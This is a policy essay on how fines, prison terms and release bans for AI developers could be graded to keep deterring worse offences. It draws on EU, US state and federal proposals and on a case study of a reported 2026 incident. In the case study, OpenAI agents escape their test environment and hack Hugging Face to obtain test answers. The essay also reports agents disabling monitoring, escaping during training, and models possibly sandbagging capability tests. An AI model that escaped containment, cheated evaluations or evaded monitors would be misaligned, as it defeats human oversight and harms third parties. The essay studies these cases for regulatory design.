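The EU AI Act ties its largest fines to a company's size. Under Article 101, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose AI model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider is liable if it intentionally or negligently breaks its obligations, withholds information, refuses access to a model or ignores a measure that the Commission has requested. The Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach when it sets the fine. The Act set August 2, 2026 as the start date for this power.

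For a developer with $100 billion in annual turnover, the European maximum is $3 billion, a thousand times the heaviest fine for a single violation in New York or Illinois. If the chance of detection is 50%, the fine would have to be $2 billion for plan A and $20 billion for plan B for the expected fine to equal the expected harm. The European maximum allows the first fine but not the second, and it is also lower than the $5 billion of extra profit from plan B. A new company with a dangerous system and almost no sales could face a maximum of €15 million.

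The Act uses "systemic" for the most serious risks from these models, and refers to significant effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It sets no threshold in deaths or money. Since the 3% limit applies to all of a provider's obligations, a breach of copyright rules and a failure to control a systemic risk carry the same maximum fine. The Act's heaviest fines, up to 7% of turnover, are for prohibited practices such as social scoring.

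The Commission also has a stronger power than the fine. It can restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A developer that expects to earn $5 billion from selling a model in Europe would lose more from a ban on sales there than from the maximum fine in this example, and the loss grows with the expected earnings. But the ban doesn't remove the developer's profits elsewhere or the benefits it gets from using the model internally.

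### Twenty years for breaking a pause or building a superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed much heavier penalties. According to *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from Sanders' office, their bill would permanently ban AI systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has written safety rules. People who violate the ban or the pause would face up to twenty years in prison, and companies would face "the corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolution.

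This would be a conduct offence with a heavy punishment, so it could produce a lot of absolute deterrence, but it would produce much less marginal deterrence. A company would face dissolution whether it carried on with an ordinary upgrade during the pause or built a system capable of overthrowing the government. If it had already decided to break the pause, building the more dangerous system would add no corporate penalty. Judges could give individuals less than twenty years for the lesser violation, but the proposal doesn't require them to.

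The penalties also apply to attempts, so the state can act before a dangerous system exists. This is essential if the system might be impossible to control afterwards. But a company that has started to violate the ban already faces dissolution, and stopping halfway might not save it.

Dissolving a company may cost its owners less than it seems, because a dissolved company normally pays its debts and then distributes what is left to its shareholders. If the state let it sell its data centres and ordinary software, investors could recover much of their money, and the employees could find jobs at a competitor. To take everything from the owners, Congress would also have to order the company to forfeit its assets.

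The summary compares the prison term to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Under federal law, helping a foreign terrorist power's nuclear weapons programme carries up to twenty years. But the Atomic Energy Act sets a penalty of twenty-five years to life for unlawfully making an atomic weapon, and lighter penalties for some other nuclear violations. The proposal lacks these graduated penalties. A similar schedule for AI might punish violations of the pause with a few years in prison and keep twenty years or more for superintelligence.

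Sanders and Casar called the bill forthcoming in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a September 3, 2026 announcement from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. They may prefer a flat maximum penalty because they want to prevent both kinds of development completely. If the threat deters every developer, the lack of graduated penalties does no harm. It would matter if a developer expected enormous gains from superintelligence, or thought that the government would never dissolve a company on which the military or the economy depended.

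### A daily fine for refusing to shut down

Another federal proposal sets penalties that add up by the day. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large developers to keep the ability to shut down their systems. A violation could cost up to $2 million a day. The penalty could reach $20 million a day if a developer refused an order from the Homeland Security secretary to act after an incident.

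Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill in July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). In late August, PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act* listed it as H.R. 9917 and still in committee.

The secretary could issue an order after unintended conduct by an AI system had killed at least ten people or done at least $100 million in economic damage. The secretary could also issue one when no harm had occurred, if a system had sabotaged a shutdown, hidden its abilities from a monitor or pursued a goal that its developer didn't intend. The government could therefore respond to a near miss with an order and punish the developer for ignoring it, without first persuading a court to estimate the chance of a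 catastrophe.

Because the penalty grows every day, the total has no fixed maximum. It could reach $100 million, the bill's threshold for economic damage, after five days of defiance, and $7.3 billion after a year. A developer with $500 billion could continue defying the bill for more than 68 years before the fines exhausted its assets.

Whether a developer would want to defy an order depends on what its system earns. The smallest covered companies take in about $1.4 million a day from their AI systems, so even the $2 million penalty for an ordinary violation exceeds their daily revenue. But a developer whose system made $50 million of profit a day would keep $30 million of it after paying the $20 million daily fine for defying an order. The fine therefore deters small developers much more than large ones, though the secretary could also ask the attorney general to sue, and a court order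 would add other pressures.

The bill's emergency measures depend more on the level of danger than its fines do. Regulators would consider a framework that matches measures to the severity and immediacy of the risk, from slowing a system down or disabling one of its capabilities to shutting it off. But a developer that refused to slow down a mildly dangerous system would face the same $20 million daily maximum as one that refused to shut down a system threatening millions of people. The secretary would have to consider the gravity of the violation, the developer's culpability and whether it came forward voluntarily when setting a penalty, but could not exceed that limit.

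### Who is reckless when an AI agent hacks?

Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy's AI Agent Accountability Act would extend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the law against hacking, to anyone who knowingly runs an AI agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss. Developers would be criminally and civilly liable if they knew, or had reason to know, what the agent could do and failed to install reasonable safeguards against hacking. MeriTalk, a news outlet that covers government technology, reported these terms in October 2026.

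"Had reason to know" is a much lower standard than the intent the hacking law usually requires. It also removes the advantage of not testing. The recklessness standard for operators is harder to apply. Recklessness normally means a person noticed a risk and disregarded it, so courts would have to decide whether to judge the agent's behaviour or the state of mind of the person who ran it.

Murphy said in a statement quoted by MeriTalk that AI executives who acted irresponsibly could go to prison for the resulting harm. The length of the sentence would depend on which penalty tier applied. If the bill used the existing tier for reckless damage, a first offence would carry up to five years even if people died, because the tiers for injury and death apply only to someone who intended the damage. Hawley has warned that an AI agent could crash a hospital emergency room. Under the reckless-damage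 tier, the maximum would be the same whether the crash killed nobody or hundreds of people, unless prosecutors charged the deaths separately.

The offence for developers could work better. If prosecutors could charge a developer for releasing an agent without reasonable safeguards, they wouldn't have to wait for it to hack anyone. The attorney general and state attorneys general could also sue to block hacking offences, including attempts. But Murphy's reference to damage suggests he mainly has punishment after an attack in mind.

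### Blocking a release

Blocking a model's release can be a stronger sanction than a fine because it takes away whatever the developer would have earned from the release. If plan B was worth $5 billion more than plan A only because the company could sell the resulting model, blocking the sale would remove that $5 billion. The government wouldn't have to estimate that gain, which it must do to set a fine under Stigler's condition.

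A draft federal bill that Anthropic has lobbied for would let the government block a model's release only if the model posed a risk of more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* (October 2026), which draws on reporting by Politico. Independent evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce would periodically examine developers and their models. Anthropic's spokesperson said the draft reflected proposals the company had been making to lawmakers since June.

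The government could block only models above the threshold, and the same block would apply to a model that might do $2 billion of damage and to one that might do $10 trillion. That is less of a problem than a flat fine would be, because a blocked developer can't pay and release the model anyway. But a block on release doesn't protect the public from a system that escapes during training or that the developer uses only internally. A developer could also run a more dangerous project than it had to, knowing that it would lose only the release if the evaluators objected. To discourage that, the government would need penalties for what happens before the release.

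Other federal proposals rely on small fixed fines. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, another bipartisan bill would require frontier developers to be audited by licensed organisations and fine them $1 million for any violation. A developer that failed to report a serious hazard would owe the same as one that filed a safety report late.

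### When a larger accident costs less

Illinois's SB 3444 would have been worse than a flat penalty schedule, because a developer could have owed less after a larger accident than after a smaller one.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), SB 3444, would have shielded frontier developers from liability for "critical harms" they did not cause intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, a developer generally had to publish a safety protocol, follow it before release and publish a report on the model. The bill defined a critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of property damage. The harm also had to involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or autonomous conduct by a model that would be a crime if a person did it.

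Suppose a negligent developer met these conditions and its model autonomously attacked a power company. The developer could owe $900 million if the attack did $900 million of damage, but would owe nothing if it did $1 billion.

The drop would also discourage containment. Suppose an attack has a 10% chance of happening and would do $2 billion of damage, or $900 million with containment. Containment would cut the expected harm from $200 million to $90 million, but it would raise the developer's expected payment from zero to $90 million, because the smaller attack would no longer be a critical harm. Even if containment were free, a developer that cared only about what it had to pay would prefer not to have it.

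A developer that deliberately left out containment for this reason would probably be acting recklessly and would lose the protection. The effect on a merely careless developer is harder for a court to detect. Such a developer would have little financial reason to look for measures that limit damage, and failing to look isn't always reckless.

The bill would also have removed liability for harms where it could still deter developers. It would have cut the penalty to zero once harm reached $1 billion, although a developer with $500 billion could pay 500 times that amount. The Future of Life Institute's model bill would instead make developers strictly liable above similar thresholds.

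Protection from liability can make a company safer if it has to take care to earn that protection, as under a negligence rule. But under SB 3444 the developer would have written its own safety protocol, so it could have earned the protection without taking much care. Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*, also points out that the bill had no way to enforce the required safety plan.

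OpenAI supported SB 3444. A spokesperson told Wired that the bill's approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology. The company also wanted state laws to lead towards a single national framework. SB 3444 would have encouraged this by accepting developers that followed European rules or signed a testing agreement with a federal agency, and it would have lapsed once the federal government passed overlapping requirements.

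Anthropic opposed it, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that the law doesn't usually require proof of intent or recklessness from companies that carry out highly dangerous activities, and that proving intent in an AI case would be very hard. Gabriel Weil, who has proposed punitive damages for near misses, said that developers would get almost complete protection in return for meeting a very weak requirement.

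By May, in written testimony quoted in Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*, Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI had told the Illinois Senate that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". She said the company had backed the bill because it contributed to a coordinated approach to safety, and that some people had mistaken its silence about the safe harbour for support. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the bill, since its sponsor had called it an initiative of OpenAI and the safe harbour was its central provision.

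The bill never reached a vote of the full Senate. The Illinois General Assembly's official record, *SB3444* (2026), shows that the Senate extended the bill's deadline three times and then sent it back to the Assignments Committee on May 22, with no later action by mid-June. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed SB 315, which became law with its audits, its $1 million and $3 million penalties, and no protection from liability.

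The comparison of penalty schedules below gives prison terms as maximums for a first offence. The Hawley–Murphy entry assumes that the bill uses the existing hacking tiers.

| Law or bill | What triggers the penalty | What makes it heavier | Where it stops rising | Harm threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Penal Code, endangerment and catastrophe offences | Recklessly endangering someone; risking or causing a catastrophe | Causing the catastrophe; acting knowingly | 1 year for risking a catastrophe; 10 years for causing one | "Catastrophe", with no figure |
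| Federal knowing endangerment | Illegal pollution that knowingly puts someone in imminent danger | Knowledge of the danger | 15 years; $1 million for a company, or twice the gain or loss | One person in danger |
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, computer damage | Damaging computers through hacking | Intent, injury or death | Life in prison | One death |
| California SB 53 (in force) | Missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents, breaking one's own framework | Severity of the violation | $1 million per violation | More than 50 people or $1 billion |
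| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much the same as in California | Severity; repetition | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 billion in the earlier version |
| Illinois SB 315 (in stages from January 2027) | Much the same, plus missing audits | Severity; repetition | $1 million, then $3 million | More than 50 people or $1 billion |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models (in force) | Intentional or negligent breach of a provider's duties | Gravity and duration; company turnover | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | "Systemic risk", with no figure |
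| Sanders–Casar bill (announced September 2026) | Breaking the pause or the ban, or attempting to | Judge's discretion, for individuals | 20 years; dissolution for a company | None |
| Hawley–Murphy bill (announced October 2026) | Running an agent that hacks; failing to install safeguards | State of mind | 5 years for reckless damage | $5,000 or another listed harm |
| AI Kill Switch Act (in committee, August 2026) | Lacking a shutdown capability; defying an emergency order | Defiance; each further day | $2 million or $20 million a day, with no limit on the total | 10 deaths or $100 million, or a loss of control |
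| Anthropic's draft bill (reported October 2026) | Risk that the model causes a catastrophe | Nothing above the threshold | A blocked release | More than 50 people or $1 billion |
| Illinois SB 3444 (stalled in May 2026) | Ordinary liability for harm | More harm, up to the threshold | Falls to zero at the threshold unless the developer was reckless or acted intentionally | 100 people or $1 billion |

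## What would graded offences for AI developers need in order to work?

Under most AI laws and bills so far, a developer that has already committed one offence has little more to lose by committing a worse one. The schedule below illustrates how legislators might avoid this, but it is not a proposal. It applies to the hypothetical developer that can pay at most $500 billion, and each fine is added to any that the developer already owes.

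| Offence | Gain from committing it | Chance of detection | Fine | Expected fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failing to file a required safety report | $50 million | 100% | $100 million | $100 million |
| Testing without required safeguards | $1 billion | 50% | $3 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Releasing a model past a known danger threshold | $5 billion | 50% | $15 billion | $7.5 billion |
| Concealing evidence of danger | $7.2 billion | 10% | $100 billion | $10 billion |
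| Defying a shutdown order | Up to $126 billion | 100% | $200 billion | $200 billion |

The fines total about $318 billion, so the developer could pay for all five offences and still have money left. At each stage, it does better by stopping. If it has failed to file its report, running an unsafe test would earn it $1 billion but add $1.5 billion in expected fines. If it has already run the test, it is $2.5 billion better off not releasing the model.

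The small fine for a missing report may not deter a company that has just run an unsafe test, which has much more to gain from not filing than a company that is merely disorganised. Raising the fine to billions would be absurd for a clerical lapse. It would be better for a missing report to trigger an inspection, which would make the regulator more likely to find the unsafe test.

Concealment needs a heavy fine because it weakens the other penalties. A developer that has run the test and released the model owes $18 billion if the state finds out. With a 50% chance of discovery, the expected fine is $9 billion. If hiding the evidence cuts that chance to 10%, the expected fine falls to $1.8 billion, which saves the developer $7.2 billion. The state would discover the concealment only in the same 10% of cases, so the fine for it has to exceed $72 billion to outweigh the saving.

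The offences may not happen in this order, though. A developer that hides the evidence before release expects to pay only $1.5 billion for releasing the model, which earns it $5 billion. To deter the release, the fine for releasing a model whose danger the developer has hidden would have to be above $50 billion instead of $15 billion. The maximum penalty is still high enough to allow this.

A shutdown order creates a similar problem. Suppose obeying would cost the developer $20 billion in lost business and let in inspectors who were certain to find what it had hidden. Its chance of paying the other $118 billion in fines would rise from 10% to 100%, adding $106 billion to the expected cost of obeying. A $200 billion fine for disobeying would exceed the two costs combined, but if it were all due on the first day, the developer would have no reason to obey on the second. The fine could instead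 grow by $2 billion a day for a hundred days, so a developer that obeyed on the fortieth day would save $120 billion. After the hundredth day the fine would stop growing, and the government would have to cut off the power itself.

These fines would be useless against a start-up with $5 billion, because the fine for an illegal release would already bankrupt it. Legislators could set fines as shares of a company's assets, but the start-up's gains from breaking the law might not be proportionally smaller. If releasing a dangerous model would double the company's value, it would gain $5 billion, while a 50% chance of losing everything would cost it $2.5 billion on average. The fine would not deter the company, so the regulator would have to block the release.

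### A reason to turn back

A developer spends weeks preparing a release and can call it off at any point before launch. The law of attempts also deals with acts that can be abandoned before they are complete. In *Deterrence and the Punishment of Attempts* (1990), Shavell argued that punishing attempts adds to deterrence by making punishment more likely, which is especially useful when the penalty for the completed crime can't be raised. Samuel Kramer's *An Economic Analysis of Criminal Attempt*, published the same year, applied marginal deterrence to the stages of a crime. If an attempt carries the same penalty as the completed crime, someone who has started has no legal reason to stop.

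Suppose the developer has scheduled an illegal release for next week, and the law already counts this as an attempt. If an attempt carries the full $15 billion fine, the developer gives up $5 billion in profit by cancelling and saves nothing in fines. Because the state detects only half of cases, the fine for an attempt must be at least $10 billion lower than the fine for a release to make cancelling worthwhile, so it can be no more than $5 billion.

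A lighter penalty for attempts also benefits developers that inspectors stop against their will, whereas the defence of renunciation benefits only those that stop by choice. The Model Penal Code punishes most attempts as heavily as completed crimes, but acquits a person who abandons the attempt completely and voluntarily. With this defence, the state could keep the fine for an attempted release at $15 billion, and a developer that cancelled the launch would save $7.5 billion on average.

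Under the Code, though, a person who gives up because the police are coming has not done so voluntarily. That rule makes sense for excusing people who have had a change of heart, but the developer's motive matters much less when the aim is to prevent a disaster. A company that learns an inspector is on the way should still have a reason to cancel the launch.

Easy forgiveness also makes it less risky to start an offence. A developer could prepare an illegal release, wait to see how closely the regulator was watching, and cancel without penalty if it seemed likely to be caught. The defence should therefore cover only the release. The developer would still owe $3 billion if it had tested the model without safeguards, just as a burglar who leaves without taking anything has still broken into the house.

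### Making it cheaper to confess

Turning back doesn't help if the danger is already outside the company, for instance because a system has escaped during a test. The developer should then tell somebody. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell set out the economics of self-reporting in 1994, and Polinsky and Shavell illustrate it with a $1,000 fine and a 10% chance of detection. An offender who says nothing faces an expected fine of $100. If the fine for confessing is $99, he confesses, and the law deters the offence almost as well as before.

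When offenders report themselves, the authorities spend less on finding them, and offenders who dislike risk no longer face a small chance of a large fine. Early reports can also limit the harm, as when a company reports a toxic leak in time for someone to contain it. If inspectors already work permanently at each frontier developer, confessions would save the state little money, so the best reason to encourage them is that they can limit harm.

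The $99 rule needs an adjustment for companies that lose customers when they admit to a violation. Let p be the chance of detection, F the ordinary fine, and R the business that the company loses once the violation is known. Silence costs p(F + R) on average, and reporting costs R plus the reduced fine. The company reports only if the reduced fine is less than

pF − (1 − p)R

For an unsafe test, F is $3 billion and p is 50%. If disclosure would cost the developer $1 billion in business, the reduced fine has to be below $1 billion, rather than $1.5 billion. This doesn't make the offence any more attractive, because the lost business offsets the lower fine.

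If the chance of detection were only 10%, the developer would stay silent even if reporting cancelled the whole fine. The fine for silence would have to be more than nine times the lost business, or over $9 billion, before any discount could persuade the developer to report. A confidential report to the regulator would reduce the lost business, but the developer would still have to warn anyone whose systems were in danger.

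The discount should also shrink with time. Once a victim has noticed the intrusion, the chance of detection rises above 10% or 50%, and a report adds much less to what the authorities would soon learn anyway.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally stop them from attempting dangerous cyber activity, to measure the most they could do, according to its statement (OpenAI, 2026). The models escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to the test.

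The harm was modest. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face found that the agents took about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, but said the only customer content they accessed was five datasets apparently connected to hacking tests. OpenAI also found that the agents had got into four accounts on other services.

The July attack revealed a danger much greater than the damage it did. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the company called the attack a "warning shot" and said highly capable agents could now get around technical controls and take dangerous actions that nobody had directed. California sued in November, and NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) lists power grids, emergency infrastructure, hospitals and banks among the targets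 the state fears could be hit. The agents in July were trying to get the answers to a test, but a system with the same abilities could do far more damage if it had a different goal.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible. OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, traced the agents' behaviour back to May, more than two months before the break-in, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping from their test environments. METR and Redwood Research, two outside organisations, published their own analysis the same day, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI had asked them to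 look only at 7 to 13 July. Their review therefore didn't cover the weeks in which OpenAI missed the signs.

Accounts differ on how OpenAI found out. In its July statement, OpenAI said its own security team had discovered the activity. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says OpenAI claims to have learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) partly reconciles the two. In that account, OpenAI investigated internally, asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials, and learned that they had already been revoked because of the attack.

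A harm-based schedule would charge OpenAI for the damage to Hugging Face and the other services. Suppose that damage came to $20 million, and that one escape in 10,000 would cause a $10 trillion disaster. The expected harm from each escape would then be about $1 billion. A developer with $500 billion could pay no more than that after a disaster, so it would expect to pay $50 million for the chance of disaster and $20 million for the ordinary damage, or about 7% of the expected harm. In practice OpenAI might not pay even the $20 million, since Hugging Face chose to work with it instead of suing.

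Under the illustrative schedule, the closest offence is testing without required safeguards, which carries a $3 billion fine. Whether OpenAI committed it would depend on which safeguards the law required. A rule against switching off the filters would prevent the tests that reveal how dangerous a model is. The law should instead require a secure test environment and monitoring good enough to detect when a system leaves it.

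The heavier offences fit less well. One of the models was a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release, and nobody had ordered the company to shut anything down. Concealment is more contentious. California says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly reported only 27 incidents, and NPR reports that the state also accuses it of stonewalling. But OpenAI gave the state the higher figure, and a company can keep an incident out of the news without hiding it from a regulator. No court has tested the allegations. OpenAI told CBS News, in *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem every major AI lab had identified.

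Unlike a harm-based schedule, a conduct-based one can also punish a developer for conduct that causes no damage. According to the complaint, an agent escaped during a training run on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI noticed within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours. Even if the escape did no damage, a conduct-based schedule could punish the company for those two hours, which would give it a reason to stop the next such run at once.

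The reduced fine for self-reporting would have been worth little to OpenAI on 21 July, because Hugging Face was already investigating and would probably have traced the agents. A report in May or June would have earned a much larger reduction and might have prevented the attack. But a company can't report warning signs it has missed, so the reduction has to come with a duty to look for them.

California seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If each of the 80 incidents counts as one violation, the total would be $400,000. The state also wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the conduct, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Taking the profits would come closer to meeting Stigler's condition, though OpenAI's earnings from a model it never sold are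 hard to estimate.

### Can regulators rank the dangers?

Nobody can measure the danger of an AI system precisely, and a schedule with dozens of steps would suggest an accuracy that regulators don't have. Most of the illustrative schedule avoids this problem by grading acts rather than danger. A court doesn't need to estimate the chance of a catastrophe to decide whether a company filed a report, ran a test without monitoring or ignored an order.

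The rule against releasing a model past a danger threshold requires regulators to judge how dangerous models are, and mistakes would do harm. If regulators compared pairs of projects and correctly picked the more dangerous one three times out of four, their fines would steer three developers towards the safer project for every one they steered towards the more dangerous one. That would usually be worthwhile, but not if the mistakes were concentrated among the newest systems, where the possible harm is largest and experience is least useful. So it seems best to have a few broad grades of offence, divided where most experts agree on which projects are more dangerous.

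Thresholds also encourage companies to stop just below them. Suppose the full $15 billion fine applies to any model that scores 50 or more on a test of dangerous abilities. A developer whose model scores 52 would pay up to $7.5 billion to bring it down to 49. If the model becomes less dangerous, the threshold has worked as intended. But the developer might instead train the model to do badly on the test, or divide its abilities between two products that each score 40.

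A fine that rose gradually would reduce the reward for such tricks. At $300 million for each point above 40, it would still reach $15 billion at a score of 90, but the same three-point reduction would save the developer only $450 million on average. The regulator could also keep some tests secret, though this wouldn't help with a model that could recognise tests in general and hide what it can do.

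### Proving what executives knew

The offences of passing a *known* threshold and *concealing* evidence both require proof of what somebody knew, which can be difficult to establish in a large company. One engineer may see an odd log entry, another may know what it means, and the executive who approves the release may have heard from neither.

This problem has already come up in the lawsuits over the Hugging Face hack. Lotz (2026) reported in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* that a public interest law group had sued OpenAI, arguing that the company is responsible for its agents' conduct. But hacking laws generally require intentional or knowing conduct (Dickinson Wright, *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent*, 2026).

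AI makes it harder still to establish who knew what. Chris Painter, the president of METR, told a Senate hearing that agents often work too fast for detailed human supervision, so companies use other AI systems to watch them (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). According to the Associated Press, OpenAI reported in October that agents deployed inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If an agent hides the evidence, no employee has concealed anything, but the lesser offence of testing without safeguards could cover that case by requiring logs that the agents can't alter.

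Inferring a company's state of mind from how it operates could reduce the difficulty. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) points to an Australian doctrine called systems intentionality, under which a corporation's policies and practices can show what it intended. He suggests that a developer with a poor safety culture and no proper process for testing its products could count as reckless even if no individual executive did. This approach would suit fines against the company better than prison for an individual, who might have had little say in the culture.

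Another option is to make executives certify what they know. American law already requires chief executives to certify their companies' financial reports. Knowingly certifying a false one carries up to ten years in prison, and doing so wilfully carries up to twenty. If executives had to certify the results of dangerous-capability tests before a release, they could not easily say later that nobody had told them.

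But a company may avoid learning about violations if knowing about them increases its penalty. Polinsky and Shavell cite Jennifer Arlen's 1994 finding that companies may have an incentive not to monitor their employees if discovering and reporting a violation makes the company liable. Companies may also have a reason to avoid written warnings, which prosecutors can use as evidence. Suppose the fine for an unsafe test rises from $3 billion to $6 billion, and managers respond by discouraging staff from putting their concerns in writing. If the chance of detection falls from 50% to 20%, the expected fine drops from $1.5 billion to $1.2 billion. Very heavy penalties also harm innocent people who are wrongly convicted and make companies too cautious about harmless work.

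The law can make warnings valuable to managers instead. If it waives the fine for a company that fixes a problem after an internal warning, a $200 million repair saves the company $1.5 billion in expected fines for the unsafe test. Ignoring a warning should carry a heavier fine than missing the danger, and suppressing a warning should count as concealment. Testing would be compulsory, so a company that avoided warnings by never testing would still commit an offence.

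### When the charges add up

Prosecutors can undo the spacing between penalties by charging the same conduct many times. If 80 losses of control counted as 80 unsafe tests at $3 billion each, the fines would come to $240 billion, nearly half of everything the hypothetical developer can pay. Concealing the evidence and releasing the model anyway would add at least $150 billion. The developer would then have at most $110 billion left to lose by defying a shutdown order, which is less than it might gain.

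A court could treat a series of similar violations as one offence, but then each violation after the first would add nothing to the fine. It would be better to add a smaller fine for each repeat. If the fine were $3 billion for the first violation and $100 million for each one after that, the total for 80 violations would be $10.9 billion. The fine for each repeat would still have to exceed the company's gain from another violation divided by the chance of detection.

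The total penalty is harder to control when several governments can punish the same company. Florida's attorney general has sued both OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, separately from California's suit. Each American state can impose its own penalties, as can the federal government and the European Union. Even a legislature that spaced its fines perfectly could not control the total unless courts deducted what the developer had already paid elsewhere. Congress could require that deduction within the United States.

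Settlements can also remove the differences in penalty between offences. A prosecutor with 80 charges may drop most of them in return for a quick payment, and Polinsky and Shavell warn that the agreed sanctions may fit the conduct less well than those a court would impose. They add that the state may be able to offset the lost deterrence by raising the original penalties. It can't raise a penalty that is already at the ceiling, so prosecutors should be least willing to drop charges of concealment and defiance.

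### A crime of endangering humanity

Some conduct seems too serious for any of these fines. The political theorist Catriona McKinnon argued in *Endangering Humanity* (2017) for a new international crime, which she called postericide. A person would commit it through intentional or reckless conduct fit to bring about the extinction, or near extinction, of humanity, even if nobody had died yet.

A crime of postericide would not raise the maximum penalty by much. The International Criminal Court can imprison people for up to thirty years, or for life if the crime is extremely grave, and national courts already impose life sentences for murder. The court tries individuals, not companies, and neither the United States nor China has joined it. The new crime would add condemnation, and perhaps a court willing to act when a developer's own government was not.

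The offence would also have no grades within it. An executive who took a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction and one who took a one-in-ten chance might both face life in prison, unless judges reserved life for the greater risk. A small chance might not make the conduct "fit" to cause extinction, so the offence might not cover the risks that developers are most likely to take.

An executive who had already committed the crime might have no reason to stop. The court's statute protects a person who completely and voluntarily abandons an attempt, but postericide would be complete as soon as humanity was in danger, so shutting the system down an hour later would be no defence. Executives might keep a dangerous system running, much as the leaders Krcmaric studied held on to power. The offence would need its own renunciation rule, with a much shorter sentence for anyone who ended the danger and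 told the authorities how.

Krook goes further than McKinnon on intent, proposing strict liability offences for developers whose AI agents create systemic risks, meaning large-scale damage to whole societies, economies or infrastructures. He compares such agents to industrial chemicals that escape into rivers, for which British law already holds companies strictly liable, and argues that the threat of liability would make developers more vigilant. He also concedes that researchers have worked on safeguards for years without stopping people from getting around them.

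Strict liability would solve the problem of proof, but after an escape, a developer that had taken every known precaution would face the same charge as one that had taken none. Developers would still have a reason to prevent escapes, since fewer escapes would mean fewer fines. Treating careful and reckless developers alike may be acceptable for a fine in the low billions, because it gives prosecutors a rule they can enforce, but it is much harder to accept for prison. A workable schedule could use strict liability for fines on escapes and unsafe tests, and require at least recklessness before an executive faced prison for endangering humanity.
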